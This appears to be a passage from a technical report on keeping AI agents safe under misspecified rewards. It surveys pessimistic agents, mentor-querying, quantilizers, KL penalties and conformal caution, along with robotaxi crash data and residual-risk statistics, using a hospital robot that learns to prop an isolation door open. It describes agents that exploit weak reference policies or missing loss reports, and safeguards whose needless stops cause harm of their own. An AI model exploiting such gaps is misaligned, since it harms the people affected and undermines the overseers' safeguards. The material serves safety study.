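"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava. In a harder one, it received 50 numbers for each cell and had no built-in lava detector. Robots that planned for the worst case entered lava in fewer runs than those that took the reward literally.

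All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target. A hospital robot that reduces everything it sees to labels such as "door" and "corridor" could miss the warning sign on an isolation room for the same reason.

The method also assumes that the written reward works well wherever the designer tested it. Suppose she tested the hospital robot in a ward with an isolation room and didn't notice that it propped the door open. If the true reward subtracts 50 points for each hour the door is open, the model with $\beta = 1$ gives her a probability of about $e^{-48}$ of choosing this reward over one that makes the robot close the door. If air pressure doesn't matter, the probability is 0.88. The robot would conclude that she doesn't mind the open door, when she had overlooked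 it.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, so they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

### Assuming the worst about the world

A robot can also be uncertain about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that assigns a probability to every world-model in a large set. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Sometimes it instead lets a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe, choose the action.

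Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$, so the denominator is the initial probability of $\mu_E$.

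Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers. Causing $E$ is worth nothing in that model, so the agent picks another action or defers to the mentor.

Nobody has to name $E$ or even recognize it as harmful. If no one has propped open the isolation door during the agent's lifetime, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not do so on its own. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. For example, if it gives $\mu_E$ an initial probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$.

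The theorem requires the true world-model to be in the agent's set, and the event must be simple enough for models in that set to detect. It also protects only against the agent's own choices. If a porter acting as mentor wedges the door open once, that event is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer covers it. Since the agent can't tell good unprecedented events from bad ones, it applies the same caution to the first delivery to a new ward.

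Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent is computationally intractable unless its set of models is very simple. They also mention earlier experiments by Gaskett, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The theorem also doesn't limit how often the agent repeats something the mentor does occasionally. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin flip, and choosing heads earns more reward. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. Likewise, if the porters prop the isolation door open once in a thousand shifts, the agent might do it much more often.

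### Asking a mentor

An agent that can learn only by trying things cannot know whether an untried action will turn out very well or cause a disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent ask a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. Small risks compound in this product. With a 99.9% chance of safety at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%.

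The agent never observes the payoffs. It learns only from the mentor's answers, using an assumption called local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. If the agent in $x$ takes the mentor's action from a similar situation $x'$ instead of $\pi^m(x)$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

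Even with this assumption, asking for help doesn't always work. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent can do almost as well as the mentor while both its rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe approach zero.

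*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less often. But the bound on its total shortfall over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting the bound on the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps if $n = 1$, and $10^{22}$ times as many if $n = 10$.

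Local generalization also fails if the robot doesn't record the type of room. The door of an isolation room may then look identical to a linen cupboard's, so the distance between the two situations is zero. Copying the mentor's answer about the cupboard is safe at the cupboard but dangerous at the isolation room, so no value of $L$ satisfies the inequality.

These results compare the agent with its mentor, who may also make mistakes. The remote worker made one when the Waymo car in Austin sent a question about a school bus.

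A human mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that must decide alone whether to act. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting can earn up to 1 or lose an unlimited amount. An algorithm that always acts at the start can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help. A cautious algorithm succeeds when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee is useful mainly when the situations can be described with few dimensions.

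### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A robot can limit how often it does unusual things by staying close to a reference policy, such as the porters' normal behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed a simple method in *Quantilizers* (2016). The robot ranks the porters' possible ways of working a shift by reward, keeps the best share $q$, and picks one from that share at random, with probability proportional to how often the porters use it.

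Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability that the porters work in way $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the robot does. The ways it keeps have a total probability of $q$ under the porters' policy. The robot rescales them to add up to 1 and drops the rest, so

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

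The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the porters would cause. Suppose they prop the isolation door open in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, and the robot picks from the best tenth of shifts. Propping the door open saves time, so all the shifts in which they do it may be in the best tenth. The robot then props the door open in at most 1 in 100 of its shifts ($0.001/0.1 = 0.01$).

This bound holds even if nobody knows about air pressure. But the designers need a reference policy safe enough that they can accept ten times its harm. At that level, with three shifts a day, the room would lose containment during about 11 shifts a year instead of about one.

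The robot also has to choose its actions for a whole shift at once. If it instead picked from the best tenth of options at each decision, a harm that takes three unusual choices in a row could become 1,000 times as likely.

Many systems instead use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy is from another. It is the average of $\ln(P(a)/P_0(a))$ when actions come from the new policy $P$, where $P_0$ is the reference policy. If the robot maximizes $\lambda$ times its reward minus this divergence, the best policy is

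$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\, e^{\lambda r(a)}.$$

Suppose a shift earns 96 points with the door propped open and 80 otherwise, and the porters prop it open in 0.1% of shifts. The robot props it open in 0.5% of shifts when $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% when $\lambda = 0.5$, and 99.99% when $\lambda = 1$.

A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than the quantilizer's limit, because KL divergence averages over all actions, while the quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth has a divergence of at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Another policy with the same divergence could prop the door open in about 43% of shifts, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

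In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues use this penalty to show that limited optimization can help even when the reward contains very little information. Their reference policy picks at random among the best policies someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designers' wishes. If some of these policies can turn out to be better than others, some combination of reward and level of optimization does better than the reference. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because too much optimization leads to catastrophe.

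The theorem guarantees that a suitable level exists but doesn't show how to find it. In the hospital calculation, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 turned a rare problem into a normal one. Marklund and colleagues describe early stopping as another way to limit optimization, since an agent with less training learns less about its environment. They point out that both methods also limit how much good a system can do.

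The reference policy may be unreliable. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues consider a reference policy learned by predicting what a trusted person would do. A good predictor is uncertain in new situations, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. The penalty for those actions is then small, and a capable agent can exploit this.

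For example, suppose the predictor has no data from a new ward and assigns a probability of 5%, rather than 0.1%, to porters propping open an isolation door there. The divergence for always propping it open then falls from 6.9 to 3.0, and the quantilizer's limit rises from 1% to 50%. Both methods therefore protect less in unfamiliar places, where the designers are also most likely to have missed something. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose a reference policy that asks for help when plausible models of the person disagree.

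### Adjusting caution after each loss

Engineers may not know in advance how cautious a system should be. Conformal decision theory adjusts the level of caution as the system runs. After each step, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution $\lambda_t$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The target $\alpha$ is the average loss the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a large loss and less cautious after a safe step. The rule closely resembles the Lagrange multiplier update for constrained Markov decision processes.

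*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses $\lambda_t$ as the weight on its overseers' penalty for departing from a fallback action. The paper assumes that the fallback never causes a loss. It also shows, under mild conditions, that above some level $\bar{\lambda}$ the agent always chooses the fallback. If caution starts no higher than $\bar{\lambda} + \eta$, the average loss after steps 0 to $t$ is at most

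$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

This follows from adding up all the updates. The total change in caution equals $\eta$ times the amount by which the total loss exceeds its target. But caution can't rise beyond $\bar{\lambda} + \eta$, because above $\bar{\lambda}$ the agent uses the fallback and has no losses. The total excess loss therefore has a fixed limit, so its average shrinks over time. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one an opponent chooses.

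The guarantee depends on observing each loss. In the earlier example of an impact penalty, a robot with a model of air pressure closed the door when the penalty's weight was above 0.8. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and changes every hour with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. If nobody reports a loss, the weight falls by 0.005 an hour. After 40 hours it reaches 0.8, and the robot starts propping the door open. If still nobody notices, the weight keeps falling and the robot becomes even less cautious while the room has no containment.

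If a nurse does report each hour with an open door as a loss of 1, each report raises the weight by 0.095, enough for about 19 more hours of caution. The robot then props the door open for one hour in 20, exactly the 5% target. The paper acknowledges that a method for controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

The guarantee allows for some errors and delays in reporting. Random errors that average zero do little damage over time, but a harm that nobody recognizes always makes the loss look smaller than it is. If reports arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound increases by $D/(t+1)$. For a robot that updates every hour, a six-month delay in reporting an infection like tuberculosis would still add 0.5 to the bound after a year. The loss is never more than 1, so such a bound would be almost useless.

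### What caution costs

The same paper measures how much caution worsens play in two text-based games, where the agent can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting someone. The researchers ran each setting ten times for 100 steps. The fallback was the available action with the fewest ethical violations.

| Setting | Violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations in *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
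|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

A target of 15% did not reduce the agent's reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. At 5%, the agent earned about 73% as much reward as the unrestricted agent in both games. A language model identified the violations using 13 listed categories, so a harm outside those categories would not have made the agent more careful.

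Another test compared adjustable caution with a fixed penalty weight in a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. Over 70 steps in winter, the agent with the fixed weight waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells. The adjustable agent never waited for more than 12 in a row and visited 36. The adjustable agent did less harm in summer (a count of 61, compared with 88) but more in winter (55, compared with 19), so its total for the two seasons was slightly higher. The paper presents the extra winter harm as worthwhile because it allowed more exploration. That judgement depends on how much an animal is worth relative to a visited cell, and each figure comes from a single run.

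### Stopping and asking on the road

Self-driving cars show how these defaults work outside simulations. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

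Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Here it made the injuries worse because the software didn't recognise that someone was underneath the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still in similar circumstances. A rule to stay still after every collision would also have prevented the dragging, but it would leave cars in traffic after minor scrapes. To choose correctly between staying still and pulling over, the software needed accurate information about the crash.

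Asking for help can fail when many systems become unsure at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that some answers were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company temporarily suspended its service.

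A backlog can form quickly when many agents ask questions at once. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If 100 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting at the end. Even if demand then returns to normal, clearing them takes another 53 minutes. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues bound how many questions one agent asks over a long period, but not how many agents ask at once.

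The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 slowed down first, which is a milder default than stopping. Slowing gives a system more time to gather information, but it prevents harm only if the system then makes a better decision.

### When stopping is itself harmful

Whether a robot should stop depends on how much harm stopping would do. If continuing would cause harm $H$ with probability $p$, and stopping would cause harm $S$, the robot should stop when $pH > S$. Suppose $H$ is 50 points. In an empty corridor, stopping might delay a parcel, a harm of 2 points, so the robot should stop if the risk is above 4%. In the doorway of the isolation room, stopping might let air escape until someone arrives, a harm of 25 points, so the robot should keep moving unless the risk is above 50%. A single threshold for uncertainty would be wrong in at least one of these places.

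Several of the guarantees assume that abstaining or falling back to a default action does no harm. Plaut sets the reward for abstaining at zero, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* assumes that the fallback causes no loss. But in that paper's animal experiment, the fallback was to stay put and the harm depended on how many animals were in the agent's cell, so an agent that waited could cause harm if animals appeared there.

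An unsafe fallback can also trap a robot that adjusts its own caution. Suppose the robot becomes more cautious whenever its loss exceeds a target of 0.05 an hour, and standing in the doorway counts as a loss of 0.1 an hour. Each hour in the doorway then raises its caution and makes it more likely to stay there, even though staying is causing the loss.

A safer fallback, such as leaving the doorway before stopping, takes some of the same foresight as a list of constraints. But the designers only have to foresee where it would be dangerous for the robot to stand still, not everything it might do in the hospital. Hospital staff can name many of these places, including fire exits, lifts and the space in front of a resuscitation trolley. They could still miss the grille that extracts the isolation room's air, and if the robot stopped against it, the fallback itself would cause the harm.

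## How can the risk that remains be measured?

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the constraints and other safeguards are in place, so it has to include the harms that safeguards cause as well as those they fail to prevent. For example, a robot that stops against the extraction grille causes harm by following its own safeguard.

### Three parts of the remaining risk

The expected harm from one kind of event is its probability multiplied by its average severity. Adding up all kinds gives

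$$R = \sum_{i \in L} p_i s_i + \sum_{i \in U} p_i s_i + \sum_{i \in G} p_i s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ in one shift and $s_i$ is its average severity. $L$ contains the listed harms that still occur, such as a collision after a sensor error. $U$ contains the unlisted harms, and $G$ contains the harms that safeguards cause. A harm caused by a safeguard belongs only in $G$, even if it is also on the list, so that nobody counts it twice.

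The hospital robot's figures might look like this:

| Kind of harm | Probability per shift | Average severity | Expected harm in 10,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, which are on the list | 4 in 10,000 | 10 points | 40 points |
| Needless stops that block a corridor | 200 in 10,000 | 0.5 points | 100 points |
| Unlisted harms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Engineers can estimate the first two rows from records. Here the needless stops do more harm in total than the collisions, so making the robot stop even more readily could increase the overall risk.

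The third row is much harder to measure. Even if engineers knew that each shift had a 3 in 10,000 chance of an unlisted harm, the expected harm over 10,000 shifts would be 15 points if the average severity were 5 and 15,000 points if it were 5,000. A few past events are a poor guide to the average. If nine harms have a severity of 1 and a tenth has a severity of 1,000, the average is about 101, but an estimate based on the first nine would be 1.

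### A reference point for severity

Severity also has to be measured against a baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against two common ones. The first is the best possible outcome, which makes a useful but imperfect robot look harmful. The second is the worst possible outcome, which is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does damage while pursuing another goal.

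They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An agent's performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing},$$

so $\eta$ measures how much of the gap between the two values the agent destroys. In one of their examples, people have already moved a small gridworld close to the state they like best and are still improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic. Knocking over a vase would also put a robot below the baseline, but only slightly.

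For the hospital, the baseline is the value of a building where porters make the deliveries, and the orthogonal value is the value of a building arranged without regard for patients or staff. Nobody can calculate the orthogonal value for a real hospital, but the definition still helps to separate a nuisance from a disaster because it is based on how much of what people have built up would be lost.

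$V$ is less suitable for describing individual accidents because it is an average and, like a budget on an average cost, can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. Benefits can also cancel out harms in $V$, so enough extra deliveries by a robot could offset an infection. Engineers therefore also need to report the range of possible severities, and to report harms separately from benefits.

### Known and unknown scenarios

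ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification or from inadequate performance, such as a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly. A misspecified reward would be an inadequate specification. Other standards cover hardware faults and cyberattacks.

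ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. Developers evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios separately from the risk of unknown ones. They can test known scenarios directly and use long-term driving, simulation and reports from cars already on the road to find unknown ones. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

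The standard covers only road vehicles, but its scheme also fits the hospital door. Propping the door open is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes a known hazardous one when the infection-control staff point it out, and a known safe one when the robot reliably closes the door.

An unforeseen situation can still lead to a listed harm. Suppose the robot hits a patient because its sensors can't detect a shiny blanket. Nobody foresaw the blanket, but the hospital records the accident because it records all collisions. An infection from the propped door would not appear in those records. Counts of listed harms therefore give some evidence about unforeseen situations, but very little about unforeseen kinds of harm.

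### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the robot works 10,000 shifts and the staff, who would recognize any unlisted harm, find none. If each shift independently has the same probability $p$ of such a harm, the chance of a clean record over $n$ shifts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 shifts, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

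One robot working three shifts a day would need about nine years to complete the test. A hundred robots would need just over a month, but their shifts would be less independent. If heating changes the airflow in winter, 10,000 shifts in July would not measure the effect. If only 100 of the shifts included an isolation room, the clean record would support an upper bound of only about 3 in 100 on the risk in those shifts.

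The reassurance a clean record gives also depends on what engineers believed beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a co-author of a later paper on the subject argues that developers always have some prior grounds for confidence, and that the useful calculation is how much safe operation adds to that confidence.

For example, suppose the probability of an unlisted harm is either one in a million or one in a thousand per shift. After 1,000 shifts without such a harm, engineers who started out 90% confident in the lower figure will be about 96% confident, while those who started at 50% will reach only about 73%. If the initial confidence comes from a hazard analysis, any gaps in that analysis make it too high.

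### Kinds of harm seen only once

Now suppose that the staff did find unlisted harms during the 10,000 shifts, and six kinds occurred exactly once. The engineers add them to the list and want to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next shift brings a kind of harm nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Here it is 6 in 10,000.

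This works because, if one of $n+1$ shifts is set aside at random, its harm is new only when it occurred in none of the other shifts, and so exactly once in all $n+1$. The chance of picking such a shift is the expected number of harms that occurred exactly once, divided by $n+1$. With 10,000 shifts, this is almost the same as dividing by $n$.

Kinds of harm that have been seen only once suggest that there may be many more that haven't been seen yet. If 600 kinds of harm each had a probability of one in a million per shift, about six would occur in 10,000 shifts. Together, the remaining kinds would still have a probability of about 6 in 10,000 in the next shift.

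The method assumes that all shifts are alike and that each brings at most one kind of harm. If several kinds can occur together, it estimates the average number of new kinds of harm per shift. Such small counts also vary a lot by chance. If the expected number of kinds of harm seen only once were 6, the actual number would be from 2 to 11 in about 96% of tests.

The staff must also decide what counts as a kind. If they counted a blocked fire exit and a blocked ward door separately and later merged them into "blocked doors", $N_1$ would fall from 6 to 4. If no kind had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, although new harms would still be possible. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the harms would be.

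### Comparing two lists

Hospitals would rather find missing hazards before the robot starts work. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many hazards two teams have both missed. An ecologist marks the animals in one catch, releases them, and checks how many animals in a second catch have marks. In a hazard analysis, the two teams' lists serve as the two catches.

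Suppose the first team lists 50 hazards, the second lists 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hazards, its own 40 must be 40% of the total, which is therefore

$$\hat{N} = \frac{50 \times 40}{20} = 100.$$

Together the teams found 70 different hazards, so they missed about 30. The two British antibiotic teams each found about 50 failures, with 17 in common. The same calculation gives a total of about 147 failures, of which both teams missed about 64.

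The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and no group of hazards is easier for both to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose each team finds each of 25 obvious hazards with probability 0.8 and each of 200 obscure ones with probability 0.1. On average, each list has 40 entries and 18 are shared, so the estimate is 89, although there are 225 hazards. If neither team knows anything about ventilation, hazards involving air pressure will be missing from the lists and from the estimate.

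The estimate can also be too high if the teams concentrate on different things, as a team of robotics engineers and a team of nurses might, and so have few entries in common. Their lists would still be more useful than those of two similar teams, because together they would cover more. The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. If the teams agreed that only 16 of the 20 shared entries were really the same, the estimated total would rise to 125.

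### How far a car would have to drive

Evidence about rare harms is hard to collect. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
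|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The second row is much higher because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. Safer cars have to drive further before there are enough deaths to measure the rate.

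Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish how safe self-driving cars are, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the public starts to use them. They recommend adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, but expect uncertainty to remain.

### What robotaxi records show

Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026, close to the smallest of the three figures for deaths, 275 million miles. That figure assumes that nobody dies. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A fair comparison has to include this death because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about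 435 million miles.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. By its own analysis, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. It had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58. If that 58 is accurate, chance alone can't explain the difference, since a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

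The human figure, however, depends on how Waymo calculates it. Waymo excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. These choices are reasonable for a city taxi, but they make a large difference. For example, the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used is 0.77 injuries per million miles, only slightly above Waymo's 0.67, though the two aren't directly comparable because the national figure counts injured people on all roads and Waymo's counts vehicles in crashes on city streets.

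*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure for injuries. The results for all crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

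To make a fair comparison, the IIHS researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22%, and only 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human, so judging a few crashes differently could noticeably change the results for a single city.

Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower traffic makes severe injuries less likely. The human average also includes people driving tired, distracted or drunk, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still be less safe than a careful person.

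*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Better equipment in new cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, which partly answers critics who object that the average car on the road is old and lacks the latest safety features.

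Less is known about other companies, which have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which lets it include every company that files reports. The comparison can show that a company has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not whether its cars are safe.

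The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or property damage involving US self-driving vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage grew 3.3 times, which implies that the number of incidents nearly doubled. The rate may have fallen by less than this, because the 2025 mileage is extrapolated and regulators stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents that year.

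### Harms missing from the records

All of these calculations start with harms that somebody has noticed and connected to the machine. If staff detect only a share $d$ of unlisted harms, a clean record over $n$ shifts limits the true probability to about

$$p \le \frac{3}{nd}.$$

With 10,000 shifts and a detection rate of 10%, the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If nobody would ever trace a case of tuberculosis to the robot, $d$ is zero and the clean record gives no bound. Good–Turing has the same weakness, since harms that nobody recognizes aren't counted among those seen once. Capture-recapture doesn't depend on incident reports, but two teams can't list a hazard that neither can imagine.

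Crash records have similar gaps. Waymo compares only crashes in which something touched its own car, because police data on human drivers follow the same rule. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the comparison would leave that crash out. It also leaves out the illegal school-bus passes, which caused no collisions, and any ambulance held up by stationary robotaxis. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, similarly argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that summary figures can play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

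Hospitals could find some of the missing harms by comparing wards. Suppose 20 wards use the robot for a year and 20 similar wards don't. If each ward normally has two infections a year and the robot adds one, the wards with the robot can expect 60 infections in total and the others 40. The expected difference of 20 is twice its standard deviation of 10, so a standard statistical test would detect the increase about half the time, even if nobody could link any particular infection to the robot.

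This only works for outcomes that the hospital already measures and that appear during the study. It would miss infections that take longer than a year to develop. It could also miss harm to wards without the robot, and if infections spread from one group of wards to the other, the difference between them would shrink.

### How much risk is acceptable?

An estimate of residual risk can't determine by itself whether a robot is safe enough. Somebody also has to set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk people are willing to tolerate. ISO 21448 includes this step in hazard evaluation, before developers plan their tests. The order matters because developers who have already seen the results may be tempted to choose a limit their car meets.

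Developers often present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analysis or operating records. Waymo describes its crash data as a check on past performance and relies on its safety case to decide whether the cars are ready for the road. It also has a formal review with acceptance criteria before deployment.

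The hospital might require the robot to cause no more expected harm than the porters it replaces. But the robot could meet this requirement and still expose visitors near the isolation room to a serious infection, if it prevented enough minor collisions. The hospital might therefore want a separate limit for severe harms.

Strict limits are hard to verify by testing. If the hospital accepted one serious loss of containment in a million shifts, engineers would need three million shifts without one, which would take a hundred robots about 27 years. Suppose they install a pressure alarm that prompts staff to close the door in time in 99% of cases, whatever caused the robot to leave it open. The robot could then leave the door open once in 10,000 shifts and still meet the hospital's limit. Engineers can test for that rate in 30,000 shifts, or about 100 days. The alarm makes testing practical,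 but only for harms that involve a loss of pressure.

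## Do such estimates still hold after the agent is retrained or meets new conditions?

Thirty thousand shifts of testing measure how often one version of the robot leaves the door open in one hospital. The result depends on the robot's policy, which determines how often the robot gets into situations where harm can happen. Suppose the tested robot props the isolation door open in 1 shift in 1,000. The engineers then retrain it, and it learns that an open door saves time. It may now prop the door open in every shift, which makes any harm from the open door 1,000 times as frequent, although the building, the reward and the list of constraints have not changed.

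Waymo's school-bus fault likewise appeared only after a software update, so miles driven with the older version couldn't have revealed it.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Engineers can sometimes correct for a change of policy by giving old records different weights. Let $\tau$ be the full course of a shift, $c(\tau)$ the harm it causes, and $P_{\text{old}}(\tau)$ and $P_{\text{new}}(\tau)$ its probabilities under the two policies. Then

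$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c] = \sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\,c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W c], \qquad W(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}.$$

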